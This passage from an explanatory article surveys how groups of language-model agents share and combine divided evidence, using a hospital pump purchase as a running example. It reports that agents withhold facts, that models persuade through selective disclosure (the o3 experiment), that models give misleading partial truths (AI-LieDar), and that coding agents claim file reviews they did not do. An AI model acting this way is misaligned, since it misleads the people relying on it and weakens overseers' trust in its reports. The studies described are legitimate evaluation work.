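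SplitQA is the task most like the hospital's problem. Two agents each hold one of the two paragraphs needed to answer a question, and two others hold irrelevant paragraphs. In one example, the question was which Eminem album includes vocals by the singer who made the album *Unapologetic*. Before training, the agent with the paragraph about Eminem never stated the fact it held, and the group gave the wrong album. After training, the agent with the other relevant paragraph said that the singer was Rihanna and that it needed to know which album she appeared on. The agent with the Eminem paragraph supplied the title in the same round.

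Agents also found mistakes more easily when they showed their data. In another task, four agents had to count how often the word "delta" appeared in 16 words divided equally among them. The untrained agents exchanged only counts and agreed on 18, more than the number of words. After training, one agent still miscounted, but it listed its words and another agent corrected the count.

The trained agents still left out many of their private facts. On HiddenBench, the share they stated rose from 69% to 74% for Qwen3-8B, from 25% to 34% for Qwen3-4B and from 10% to 15% for Gemma. GPT-5 mini judged the conversations from three of the tasks and found that agents withheld information in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. But it found that agents ignored one another's input less often (22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%) and went ahead less often without a clarification they needed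 (32.0%, down from 36.4%).

CoSIR can calculate rewards because the training task has a complete table and a known answer. To use the same rewards for open questions, such as whether to buy the pumps, a developer would need some other way to value a message.

### Deciding who speaks next

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, leave the models unchanged and add a controller that runs the discussion. Before each turn, every agent privately gives a probability for each option. From these probabilities and the messages so far, the system measures:

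- how uncertain the group is
- how much its members disagree
- whether the last message repeated known information
- whether it added useful evidence
- how long the discussion has become
- whether the group has grown confident too early

It combines these measures into one score, $J$, where lower is better.

The controller then chooses what to ask for next. If it wants an agent to challenge the leading option or explain a disagreement, it picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the group's average. Requests for a new fact or for brief evidence about an option go to the agent that has spoken least. This works without knowing which agent holds the missing evidence, because an agent that has said little is more likely to have evidence left to share. Some versions of the controller can also end the discussion with a vote.

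Babu and colleagues tested four controllers: a set of fixed rules, a small neural network, a language model, and a language model that can also call a vote. Each controller proposes an action, and the system checks the proposal by trying every available action from the same point in the discussion. An action's *regret* is the difference between the score $J$ it leads to and the best score any action leads to.

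To decide how much regret to accept, the researchers record the regret of the controller's proposals in $n$ earlier discussions, separately for each round. The threshold for a round is the $k$-th smallest of these values, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With 19 earlier discussions and $\alpha = 10\%$, the threshold is the 18th smallest value. If a new discussion is like the earlier ones, its regret is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it stays within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This method is called *conformal prediction*. When a proposal exceeds the threshold, the system uses the action with the lowest regret instead.

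The guarantee concerns only $J$. It doesn't ensure that the group will reach the right answer, or even that a better $J$ makes the right answer more likely. A controller that usually chooses badly would get a high threshold, so its typical bad choices would pass. The guarantee also covers each round separately. If the rounds were independent, the proposals in all ten of ten rounds would stay within a 90% threshold only about 35% of the time.

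The check also seems to add little in practice. To calculate the regret of one proposal, the system has to try all the alternatives, so it has already found the action with the best $J$ and could simply take it. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, groups with the rule-based controller averaged 83.0% with the check and 82.4% without it.

Groups that spoke in a fixed order scored just over 25% on average, and agents that received all the facts and voted without discussion scored 70%. The rule-based controller's 83% is therefore a large improvement, but the instructions to the speakers may explain much of it. Babu and colleagues told them to share relevant evidence and to say clearly if it ruled out an option, which is what HiddenBench requires. A researcher could separate the controller's effect from that of the instructions by giving the same instructions to agents that speak in a fixed order.

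Other results also suggest that the exact choice of action matters less than asking for evidence at all. When the system chose at random among the actions within the threshold, groups of Qwen3-8B agents still scored 83% with two of the controllers. Removing any one type of request lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average.

HiddenBench results from different papers may not be directly comparable. Groups of the same untrained Qwen3-8B model scored 64% in the CoSIR experiments but 15% in the fixed-order discussions that Babu and colleagues used for comparison. The CoSIR agents could reason at length before giving their final answers, which may explain part of the difference.

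In a second test of Consilience, groups of travellers with different preferences chose among four holiday plans. The controller that could call a vote scored 67%, compared with 50% for fixed-order discussion and 37% for agents that received all the preferences but did not discuss them. The agents had no reason to misstate their preferences, but a real traveller who dislikes flying might exaggerate or leave out that the train is slow.

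### Misleading someone with true statements

Suppose the pump manufacturer provides an agent to answer the hospital's questions. The agent could truthfully say that the safety certificate is valid for two more years and that the Lyon plant has an excellent record, without mentioning that production has moved to Gdańsk. Economists study such situations as *persuasion games*, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do (Milgrom 2008, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*). The seller can withhold this information but can't falsify it.

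A buyer can sometimes learn everything anyway by treating silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Milgrom's in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose an independent laboratory has graded each manufacturer's pumps from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and hospitals pay more for a higher expected grade. Each manufacturer's agent can show the grade or say nothing.

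If all the agents said nothing, hospitals would expect a grade of 3. Agents with a 4 or 5 would therefore gain by showing their grades. Silence would then mean a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so agents with a 3 would also show theirs. The average for silence would fall to 1.5, and agents with a 2 would show theirs too. Only agents with the lowest grade would have no reason to disclose it, and hospitals would infer that grade from their silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

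It stops early if the hospital doesn't know whether an agent has anything to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common finding when a speaker can't prove that it lacks evidence. Suppose half the manufacturers never had their pumps tested, and that untested pumps are as good on average as tested ones. Agents whose pumps got a 1 or 2 can then stay silent, and the hospital can't tell whether those pumps were tested. The hospital would expect a silent manufacturer's pumps to have a grade of about 2.6, so agents with a 3 or higher would still disclose.

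Disclosure must also cost little. If showing the grade costs a manufacturer the equivalent of 1.2 grade points, agents with a 1, 2 or 3 will stay silent. The hospital will then expect a silent agent's grade to be 2 on average, so an agent with a 3 would gain only 1 point by disclosing it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that when listeners are uncertain about these costs, speakers may even systematically disclose unfavourable news.

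Finally, the listener must be able to check what the speaker shows, know what the speaker wants, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Developers can arrange some of this for language-model agents. If one company runs all the agents, its software can record which files each one opened, and the coordinator can ask why an agent opened a file about Gdańsk but didn't report it. A hospital usually can't see such records for a manufacturer's agent. It can require the agent to attach original documents, but it may still need to confirm with the issuers that they are genuine.

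Without such checks, a developer can't assume that agents will tell only the truth. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, describes AI-LieDar, a test in which models talk to simulated users when being truthful conflicts with being useful. AI-LieDar counts misleading omissions as partial truths, and the models were fully truthful less than half the time.

Quoting a document takes a language model few tokens, but agents may still withhold information that they consider unsafe to share. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tested seller agents on ten models. When a check showed that their environment was not secure, all ten disclosed less than when they had only a written claim of security. The reductions ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4. A check that confirmed security did not consistently make the models disclose more.

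### How well listeners notice what is missing

Models can respond sensibly to the evidence they see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models judge criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court. The larger models' estimates roughly followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. But the prosecution eventually revealed all the evidence in every case, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would become suspicious if the prosecution left something out.

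Selective disclosure works well against a listener that never becomes suspicious. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a persuader knows nine facts about three policy proposals. The target lacks four of these facts and at first prefers a proposal that the persuader dislikes. If the target learned all four, it would switch to a second proposal that the persuader also dislikes, so the persuader can succeed only by revealing some of them and withholding others.

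For example, the persuader wants the target to choose AI regulation proposal A instead of C. The persuader says that A would speed up development, which the target likes, and that C would reduce safety, which the target dislikes. The target switches to A. It would have chosen B if it had also learned that B would speed up development and increase public trust.

In the first experiment, the target was a program that believed every disclosure. When persuaders could see what the target knew and wanted, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded it 65% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find this out by asking, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and people 29%. The model asked fewer questions than people (an average of 4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). Revealing facts without knowing what the target wanted often worked against the persuader.

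Hiding its preferences may give a coordinator little protection. In a second experiment, people played the target's role with assigned preferences, and the o3 model persuaded them 51% of the time without seeing those preferences, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Asking for the same facts about every option is probably safer, since the persuader's strategy depends on keeping the target from learning about B.

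Even full disclosure doesn't always help when agents act in their own interests. It helps them find the evidence, but they must still agree on what to do with it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much information agents had in trade, bargaining and auctions. In trade, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains but increased GPT-6 Luna's. In bargaining, full information led GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 to propose more balanced offers but reach less balanced outcomes.

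### Setting agents against one another

A listener that takes everything at face value can sometimes rely on competition between speakers. Milgrom and Roberts analysed this in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose two agents have all the documents about the pumps, and one wants the hospital to buy while the other wants it to refuse. If the hospital is about to decide differently than it would with all the evidence, one of the agents will prefer the fully informed decision and can bring it about by showing the missing documents.

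The argument depends on the agents' interests being opposed enough that, for every mistaken decision, at least one agent prefers the decision that the full evidence supports. Two manufacturers whose pumps have the same defect might both keep quiet about it, even though they compete for the sale. The hospital would then still need to be suspicious of their silence.

Competition can also fail when the evidence is divided. If only the agent that wants a sale has read the note about Gdańsk, the opposing agent can't disclose it. A developer who has agents compete should therefore give both the same sources, or at least let each search the other's. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) finds a similar weakness in theory. Its guarantee against choosing the wrong winner is weaker when debaters can't see which arguments are available to each other, and it proves that no rule can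 improve on the weaker guarantee's rate in general.

Opposed agents may also search more thoroughly. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) study a decision-maker who can reward investigators only according to the final decision. Suppose a search for reasons to buy the pumps and an independent search for reasons to reject them each succeed 30% of the time. The hospital buys the pumps if it finds only reasons to buy, rejects them if it finds only reasons to reject, and otherwise postpones the decision.

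If a single investigator earns a reward whenever the hospital reaches a decision, searching one side gives a 30% chance of the reward. Searching both adds only 12 percentage points, raising the chance to 42%, because the hospital postpones its decision when there are reasons on both sides. An investigator who does find evidence on both sides would therefore gain by hiding some of it.

Now suppose one advocate earns a reward if the hospital buys, and another if it rejects. Each has a 21% chance of winning if both search, and no chance without searching. If each search costs the searcher $c$, the rewards needed to make both searches worthwhile total $2c$ on average for the two advocates but $3.5c$ for the single investigator. Each advocate would still like to hide unfavourable evidence, but the other has a reason to look for it.

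Language-model agents don't need wages to follow an instruction to look for evidence on both sides. The problem could still arise if a developer rewarded an agent during training for reaching a firm recommendation, because the agent might learn to stop searching once it had enough evidence to make one. A simple precaution is to assign the cases for and against buying to separate agents, and not to reward either for finding nothing on the other side.

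Experiments on debate between language models test part of this idea. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines an *information-asymmetric debate* as one in which two models read the same text and argue for opposite answers, while a judge sees only their arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, judges could do better with a debate than with a single adviser arguing for one answer. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the text. Debate therefore seems to help partly by bringing out evidence that the judge lacks. A coordinator needs the same help from agents that have read different files.

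The coordinator still has to judge the arguments well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Human judges without specialist knowledge corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI judges, such as GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, did not. The debaters had no special access to the correct answers, so the experiment tested a difference in ability more than a difference in evidence. It suggests that a developer who uses strong models as advocates should be wary of saving money by using a weaker model as the coordinator.

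## How the parts are merged into one answer

After the agents have passed on their evidence, someone still has to combine it. The hospital's question needs only one step, noticing that the certificate names Lyon but the pumps come from Gdańsk. Other questions need long calculations, a choice between conflicting judgments, or a short report that draws on hundreds of findings. Groups can fail at any of these even when no evidence is missing.

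### Groups that calculate together

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can compute exact answers from divided data. Its 30 tasks resemble programming exercises and fall into three levels by how much the agents must communicate. At level I, each agent can work on its own part and send one result to a collector. Finding the largest number is one such task. At level II, agents mainly need information from their neighbours. For example, to compute running totals along a sequence, each agent needs the total of everything before its own part. At level III, any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data, as when the group sorts all the numbers.

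The groups had 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, with no agent in charge. The agents were told that none of them could solve the task alone. Depending on the version, they sent direct messages, broadcast to everyone, or wrote to shared files. After up to 100 rounds, each agent submitted its own answer. The *success rate* is the average share of agents that submitted the correct answer.

Over 1,620 runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. The best way of communicating differed between models. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts (40%, compared with 32% for shared files), while GPT-OSS did best with direct messages (20%) and worst with broadcasts (14%). The table shows DeepSeek's success rates by level and group size.

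| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Larger groups also had more data to process, because each agent's part stayed about the same size. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a single agent all the data for each group size, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of dividing it. The next table averages the results for GPT-OSS-120B over the three levels. It has two columns for groups because the paper gives two sets of success rates for them, one in the comparison with single agents and one in the main results.

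| Size of the group sharing the data | Single agent with all the data | Group (comparison) | Group (main results) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 62% | 34% |
| 5 | 79% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 70% | 27% | 14% |
| 20 | 48% | 23% | 13% |
| 50 | 30% | 8% | 5% |
| 100 | 14% | 5% | 6% |

The two sets differ by almost a factor of two for the smaller groups, so exactly how much dividing the data hurts performance is uncertain. But in both sets, the single agent beats the group at every size.

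The agents often communicated in ways that suited the task. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent. For running totals they wrote mostly to their neighbours, and for sorting they wrote to almost everyone. But groups with an obvious collector, meaning an agent that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, succeeded less often than groups without one. At level III, the success rate was 0% with a collector and 33% without. Liu and colleagues conclude that the collector becomes overwhelmed. That is plausible, but if collectors emerged mainly in large groups, which rarely succeeded at level III anyway, the same difference would appear even if collectors did no harm.

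### Whether the evidence had arrived

Liu and colleagues argue that the agents usually had the information they needed but failed to combine it. Their main evidence is a second measure, the *partial correctness score*, which gives credit for partly right answers. On level I tasks, DeepSeek had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. The researchers take the 26-point gap as a sign that the agents together held nearly all the data but could not turn it into the right answer.

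The gap does not show this, because the partial score at level I is the share of agents whose answers came within some tolerance of the truth, and an agent can come close with much of the data missing. Suppose 100 agents each hold ten random numbers between 1 and 1,000, and one of them has the numbers from only 60 agents, including its own. Its estimate of the overall average will typically be off by one or two per cent. If the task is to find the largest number, an agent with 90 of the 100 parts has a 90% chance of being exactly right, so even full success does not prove that the agents received all the evidence.

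At level III, groups of 50 or more had a success rate of zero but a partial score of 8% to 16%. For sorting, the partial score is the length of the longest correctly ordered sequence, as a share of the full list. An agent that received a tenth of the numbers and sorted them perfectly would therefore score about 10%. Agents would be expected to score in this range if they did well at combining the evidence they received, but most of the evidence never reached them.

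The records of the discussions are better evidence. Liu and colleagues classified the failures in about 300 runs, and a run could have more than one kind:

- In 112 runs, an agent submitted its answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In one group of 100, an agent answered after receiving data from 28.
- In 90 runs, agents submitted different answers. One group of 100 that had to compute a checksum (a number that depends on every piece of the data) produced 12 answers, although 86 agents agreed on one of them.
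- In 86 runs, an agent had demonstrably received all the data and still got the answer wrong, such as 619 instead of 620.

The 86 runs show that agents sometimes fail to combine evidence they have, but missing evidence was more common. In 67 runs there was a premature answer but no such calculation error, and in 41 there was a calculation error but no premature answer. Liu and colleagues count both as failures of reasoning, since an agent that answers too early has misjudged whether it knows enough. The difference matters to developers because software can prevent premature answers by rejecting any answer given before every agent has reported, but that would not help an agent that adds up the reports incorrectly.

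The single agent's results help separate the two problems. If every member of a group had received all the data, each should have done about as well as the single agent. When given the data for two agents, the single agent failed 11% of the time, while groups of two failed at least 38% of the time. Most of those groups' failures therefore came from working as a group, through missing data, premature answers or other agents' mistakes. When given the data for 100 agents, the single agent failed 86% of the time, so perfect communication would have helped the largest groups very little. The split isn't exact, because a group can divide the arithmetic among its members, while a single agent has to do it all.

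Some tasks were evidently too hard for the models regardless of what information they received. DeepSeek groups computed an average correctly 76% of the time but a standard deviation only 17% of the time. Both need the same numbers, but the standard deviation takes a longer calculation. The groups never computed a moving average correctly, even with only two agents. The agents could only communicate, wait and submit an answer. A coordinator that can run a short program on the numbers it receives would avoid many of these errors.

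A round of strategy discussion before the agents exchanged data raised DeepSeek's success rate with direct messages from 40% to 47% at level II and from 12% to 18% at level III. Successful groups also tended to confirm that they agreed before going on. In one run, five agents sent their results to a collector, which computed the average and sent it back. All five checked it, and the task took four rounds.

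### Why two benchmarks find different weak points

HiddenBench, the test built from hidden profiles, seems to contradict Silo-Bench. The agents in HiddenBench failed mainly because they did not share their facts, and they combined the facts almost perfectly once the researchers made them share everything.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built the tasks. GPT-4.1 could usually solve most HiddenBench tasks when it had all the facts, so their evidence is easy to combine. Many Silo-Bench tasks are hard even with all the facts, including some that a single agent with all the data almost always gets wrong.

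Agents in Silo-Bench can easily tell what to disclose. An agent helping to sort a list knows that every number in its part matters, and it knows from the instructions that the others lack those numbers. It can send them all, since an average part is only about 300 tokens long. A HiddenBench agent has room for only one or two sentences and has to recognise for itself that a remark about a river's level could decide the question.

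The two tests also used mostly different models and provide different evidence about the cause. HiddenBench changed one step, disclosure, and the success rate rose, which is stronger evidence of the cause than a gap between two scores. But HiddenBench provides little evidence about long calculations, and Silo-Bench provides little about facts whose relevance is unclear. The question about the pumps is closer to HiddenBench because the relevant facts are hard to recognise and easy to combine. A question about the total cost of 400 pumps under six maintenance contracts would be closer to Silo-Bench.

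### Counting verdicts and counting findings

When agents disagree, a coordinator may simply take a vote. The result can depend on what they vote on. Suppose the hospital should buy the pumps only if the safety certificate covers them and they fit the hospital's tubing. Three agents have read different documents and reached these judgments:

| | Does the certificate cover the pumps? | Do they fit the tubing? | Should the hospital buy? |
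|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The hospital refuses the pumps by two votes to one if the coordinator counts verdicts, but buys them if the coordinator counts votes on each of the two premises and draws the conclusion itself. Each agent has reasoned correctly from its own judgments, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem, the *discursive dilemma*, in 2002. More premises can make the conflict more extreme. If five agents each reject a different one of five necessary conditions, every condition passes by four votes to one, although no agent thinks the hospital should buy.

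List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their result covers any rule that turns the agents' yes-or-no judgments on two premises and their conjunction into group judgments. If such a rule accepts every consistent set of individual judgments and treats all agents alike and all statements alike, it will sometimes leave a statement undecided or give conflicting answers. A coordinator can avoid this by treating the statements differently. It can use the agents' judgments to settle only the premises, and then work out the verdict from those.

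Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of everything else. A majority of three is then right about a given premise 90% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on premises leads the hospital to buy about 80% of the time, and voting on verdicts about 70%. If only one premise is true, voting on premises leads to a mistaken purchase 9% of the time, and voting on verdicts 7%. Voting on premises therefore makes the hospital less likely to miss good pumps but slightly more likely to buy bad ones.

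That calculation assumes that all three agents can judge both premises equally well, which is unlikely when they have read different documents. Suppose only Agent 3 has read the certificate, which covers a different model, and the other two accepted that premise because of a sentence in the manufacturer's brochure. Suppose also that only Agent 2 has measured the tubing and found that it does not fit. Both premises are then false, but voting on them would lead the hospital to buy pumps that it can neither connect nor legally rely on.

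In another case with the same votes, Agent 1 has read the current certificate and the current specifications. Agent 2 has an old tubing catalogue, and Agent 3 has an expired certificate. Here the hospital should buy the pumps, but voting on verdicts would lead it to refuse. Since the same votes can come from evidence that requires opposite decisions, no way of counting them can be right in both cases.

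A coordinator therefore needs each agent's findings and the document each finding came from. It can then rely on the agent that read the certificate for what the certificate covers, even if all the others disagree. Voting makes more sense when the agents have read the same material and any of them might have misread it.

### Findings that disappear from the final report

When the answer is a long report, the coordinator also has to decide which findings to include. Systems that search many sources and write such reports are called *deep research* systems. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) presents ClaimProbe, a method that splits a deep research report into separate claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It measures how many claims are invented, how many cite the wrong source, how sound the citations are, and how many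 of the necessary facts the report contains.

Strong systems sometimes left out key evidence that they had retrieved, or credited claims to the wrong source, while their scores on ordinary quality tests stayed about the same. Those tests use *rubrics*, lists of criteria for the report as a whole, which could miss an omission. For example, a report that discusses the pumps' safety approval at length may satisfy a criterion about safety even if it doesn't say that the approval covers only pumps made in Lyon.

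Wu also built ClaimWriter, which replaces only the part of a system that writes the report. It extracts individual facts from the sources and links each fact to its source. It then assigns the facts to sections of an outline based on the user's question, and drafts each section from its assigned facts. In the hospital's case, one fact might be "the certificate covers pumps made in Lyon", linked to the second page of the certificate. That fact, including the restriction to Lyon, would be part of the input when ClaimWriter drafted the section on safety.

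In three existing deep research systems, ClaimWriter reduced invented claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5 and raised the share of necessary facts that reports included by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed largely the same. Since only the writer changed, the gain in necessary facts came from better use of evidence rather than better searches. Reports would still be incomplete, though. If the original writer included half of the necessary facts, ClaimWriter would include between 60% and 85%.

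The outline could also cause omissions. If it has no section on where the manufacturer makes its pumps, the coordinator may leave out the note about Gdańsk. The coordinator could reduce this risk by listing facts that fit no section and reviewing the list before finishing the report.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives further support for writing from extracted evidence. Two agents, Luna and Sonnet 5, revised their reports without new searches. Their rubric scores rose by 0.4 and 1.1 points when they received no added material, and by 4.4 and 12.0 points when they received evidence that a separate program had collected to check the reports. Revising with this evidence matched or beat revising with the full text of every cited document, and used between a tenth and a fifth as many tokens. But ClaimProbe showed that rubric scores can stay stable while a report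 omits important evidence.

Newer models also lose evidence between finding it and citing it. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), models investigate cyberattacks by searching records of computer activity, and their reports should cite evidence for each of the attacker's actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never obtained the available evidence for 20.0% of the actions. For another 22.4%, it obtained enough evidence but did not keep it in its final citations. Better searches would have addressed less than half of these failures.

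Some omissions are deliberate, since a useful report can't repeat everything its writer has read. *DRBench Pro* (2026) suggests that a model may leave retrieved knowledge out of a report because of its own preferences about what to include. Counting the missing findings doesn't show which omissions were harmful. A developer can test an omission by putting the finding back, asking for the conclusion again and seeing whether it changes.

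A coordinator may also stop combining evidence because one document already seems to answer the question. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this by keeping the question and the truthful records the same and adding one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. Agents sometimes came across the records that supported the right answer but still adopted the wrong one from the added document. In the hospital case, that document might be a trade magazine stating that "all current models are certified". The coordinator would have to combine the certificate and the accounts itself to find that this is false.

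Even a careful writer depends on the agents to describe their own work honestly. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 agents to review collections of files (*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, 2026). In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. When agents left files unopened without telling the user, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. Subagents increased the number of files covered but did not make the reports honest. A coordinator that merges ten reports of "no defects found" should therefore take the list of opened files from the software's log instead of from the agents.

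Keeping the link between each claim and its source also helps after the report is finished. When Wu changed the sources, ClaimWriter carried the changed facts into the revised reports more often and at lower cost than the other updating methods. If a regulator later withdrew the pumps' certificate, the coordinator could find every sentence that relied on it without repeating the whole investigation.

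## When agreement among agents shows that nothing was missed

Agreement shows that a group has used all its evidence only under fairly strict conditions, and it can't show that the group has found all the relevant evidence. Suppose all three of the hospital's agents recommend the pumps. The agents reading the accounts and the certificate can both do so honestly, since neither has an objection until it sees the other's document. The coordinator would therefore be wrong to conclude that nothing is missing just because no agent raised a serious objection.

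### Why rational agents end up agreeing

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that rational agents can't "agree to disagree". *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) sets out three assumptions under which their estimates must be equal. The agents have a *common prior*, which means they would give the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence. They update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their current estimates are also common knowledge, which means each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

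The proof starts from all the situations that the agents' common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate is 25%, she would give 25% in each of them, so the event has a 25% probability across all of them together. The same is true of Bob's estimate. With a common prior, the event has only one probability across those situations, so the two estimates match. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends the result by limiting how far apart the estimates can be when they are only approximately common knowledge.

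Agents can reach common knowledge by taking turns announcing their estimates. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that they will agree after finitely many messages if there are finitely many possible situations.

Suppose a pump comes from one of ten equally likely batches, and batches 4 and 5 have faulty seals. Alice knows which production line made the pump. Line A made batches 1 to 4, line B made 5 to 8, and line C made 9 and 10. Bob knows which month the pump was made. The factory made batches 1 to 5 in June, 6 to 9 in July and 10 in August. Both know this schedule and which batches are faulty. The pump came from line A in June.

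| Speaker | Estimated chance of a fault | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 25% (one of line A's four batches) | It isn't line C, or she would have said 0% |
| Bob | 40% (two of June's five batches) | It is June, or he would have said 0% |
| Alice | 25% again | It is line A, because for line B she would now say 100% |
| Bob | 25% | Nothing new |

Bob learns the production line because Alice does *not* change her estimate. Someone with all the evidence would also say 25%, so this exchange has used all of it.

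Agreement can be quick. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such agents can very probably come within $\varepsilon$ of each other by exchanging a number of bits proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, however much each of them knows. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives a simple reason for this. An outside listener learns at least a certain amount about the answer from each round of substantial disagreement, and a yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty to remove. Two agents with a thousand pages each can therefore agree after a few messages that are too short to carry the contents of those pages.

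### Agreement on the wrong answer

If Alice and Bob have each seen a different one of the two coins in the closed box, they immediately agree on a 50% chance that the coins match and never change their estimates. Like the agents with the connector types, they learn nothing from each other's estimates, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this *false consensus*.

False consensus is more likely when agents announce only their preferred answers. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a yes-or-no question that depends on three independent facts, each a plus or a minus. Alice knows the first and third facts, and Bob knows the second. In one version, the chance of a yes starts at 50% and changes as follows:

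- It rises by 20 points if the first fact is a plus, and otherwise falls by 20.
- It rises by 15 points if the first two facts match, and otherwise falls by 15.
- It rises by 10 points if the number of minuses among all three is even, and otherwise falls by 10.

Suppose the facts are plus, minus and plus. If the agents announce probabilities, Alice says 70%, Bob says 55%, and Alice then says 45%, the correct figure given all three facts. If they announce only answers, Alice says "yes" and so does Bob. He would have said "yes" whether the second fact was plus or minus, so Alice learns nothing and says "yes" again. They agree on "yes" although their combined evidence favours "no". In this version, such a mistake happens a quarter of the time.

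Asking language models for probabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Shi and colleagues gave two agents different views of a maze, the probabilities they stated were often no more useful than the moves they proposed. Models can be overconfident and can drift towards what the previous speaker said. Correcting the probabilities for these biases improved the results with every model tested.

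### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a condition that rules out false consensus. Let $A$ be Alice's evidence, $B$ Bob's, and $Y$ the quantity between 0 and 1 that they want to estimate. At any point in their conversation, a listener knows only that $A$ is in some set $S$ and $B$ is in some set $T$. Write $\mu$ for the best estimate of $Y$ given the information in its subscript. The evidence satisfies *rectangle substitutes* if, for every $S$ and $T$,

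$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{S,B})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{A,B})^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{S,T})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu_{A,T})^2\big],$$

where the averages cover the cases with $A$ in $S$ and $B$ in $T$. The left side is the amount by which Alice's evidence reduces the squared error of someone who already has Bob's. The right side is the reduction for someone who has only heard the conversation. Alice's evidence must therefore never become more valuable because the listener also has Bob's. The coins violate the condition badly, because the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0.

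If the condition holds and the agents end with estimates $a$ and $b$, then

$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\big[(a-b)^2\big] \le \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{A,B}-a)^2\big] \le 10\,\varepsilon^{1/3},$$

and the same bound holds for $b$. Agents that nearly agree are then close to what a full-information reader would say, whatever procedure they used to reach agreement.

The guarantee is weak unless the agents agree almost exactly. If their estimates typically differ by one percentage point, the bound on the squared error is about 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can guarantee by always estimating 50%. The bound guarantees a typical error of at most ten points only if the estimates typically differ by no more than about 0.006 of a point. This is a worst-case bound, so real groups may do much better.

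The condition is also "quite strong", as Frongillo and colleagues put it, because it must hold at every stage that a conversation might reach. Two documents could be substitutes at the start and become complements after one message. If the condition fails by at most $\delta$ on average, the bound becomes $10\varepsilon^{1/3} + \delta$, so a small violation loosens the bound only slightly.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a similar result for any number of agents whose private evidence is conditionally independent given the answer. If each agent's private evidence would add at most $\varepsilon$ bits of information about the answer after the discussion, then the private evidence of all $n$ agents together would add at most $n\varepsilon$ bits. With five agents and a limit of 0.01 bits each, the group has left at most 0.05 bits unused.

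Identical first reports don't meet these requirements. The three agents in the machine inspection all thought a fault was likely, although their combined evidence pointed the other way. Their private readings were conditionally independent, as the theorem requires, but they had not yet responded to one another. If each had heard the others' estimates and known how they were reached, all three would have changed their minds. A coordinator should look for agreement after the agents have updated on one another's estimates.

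### Agreement without a shared prior

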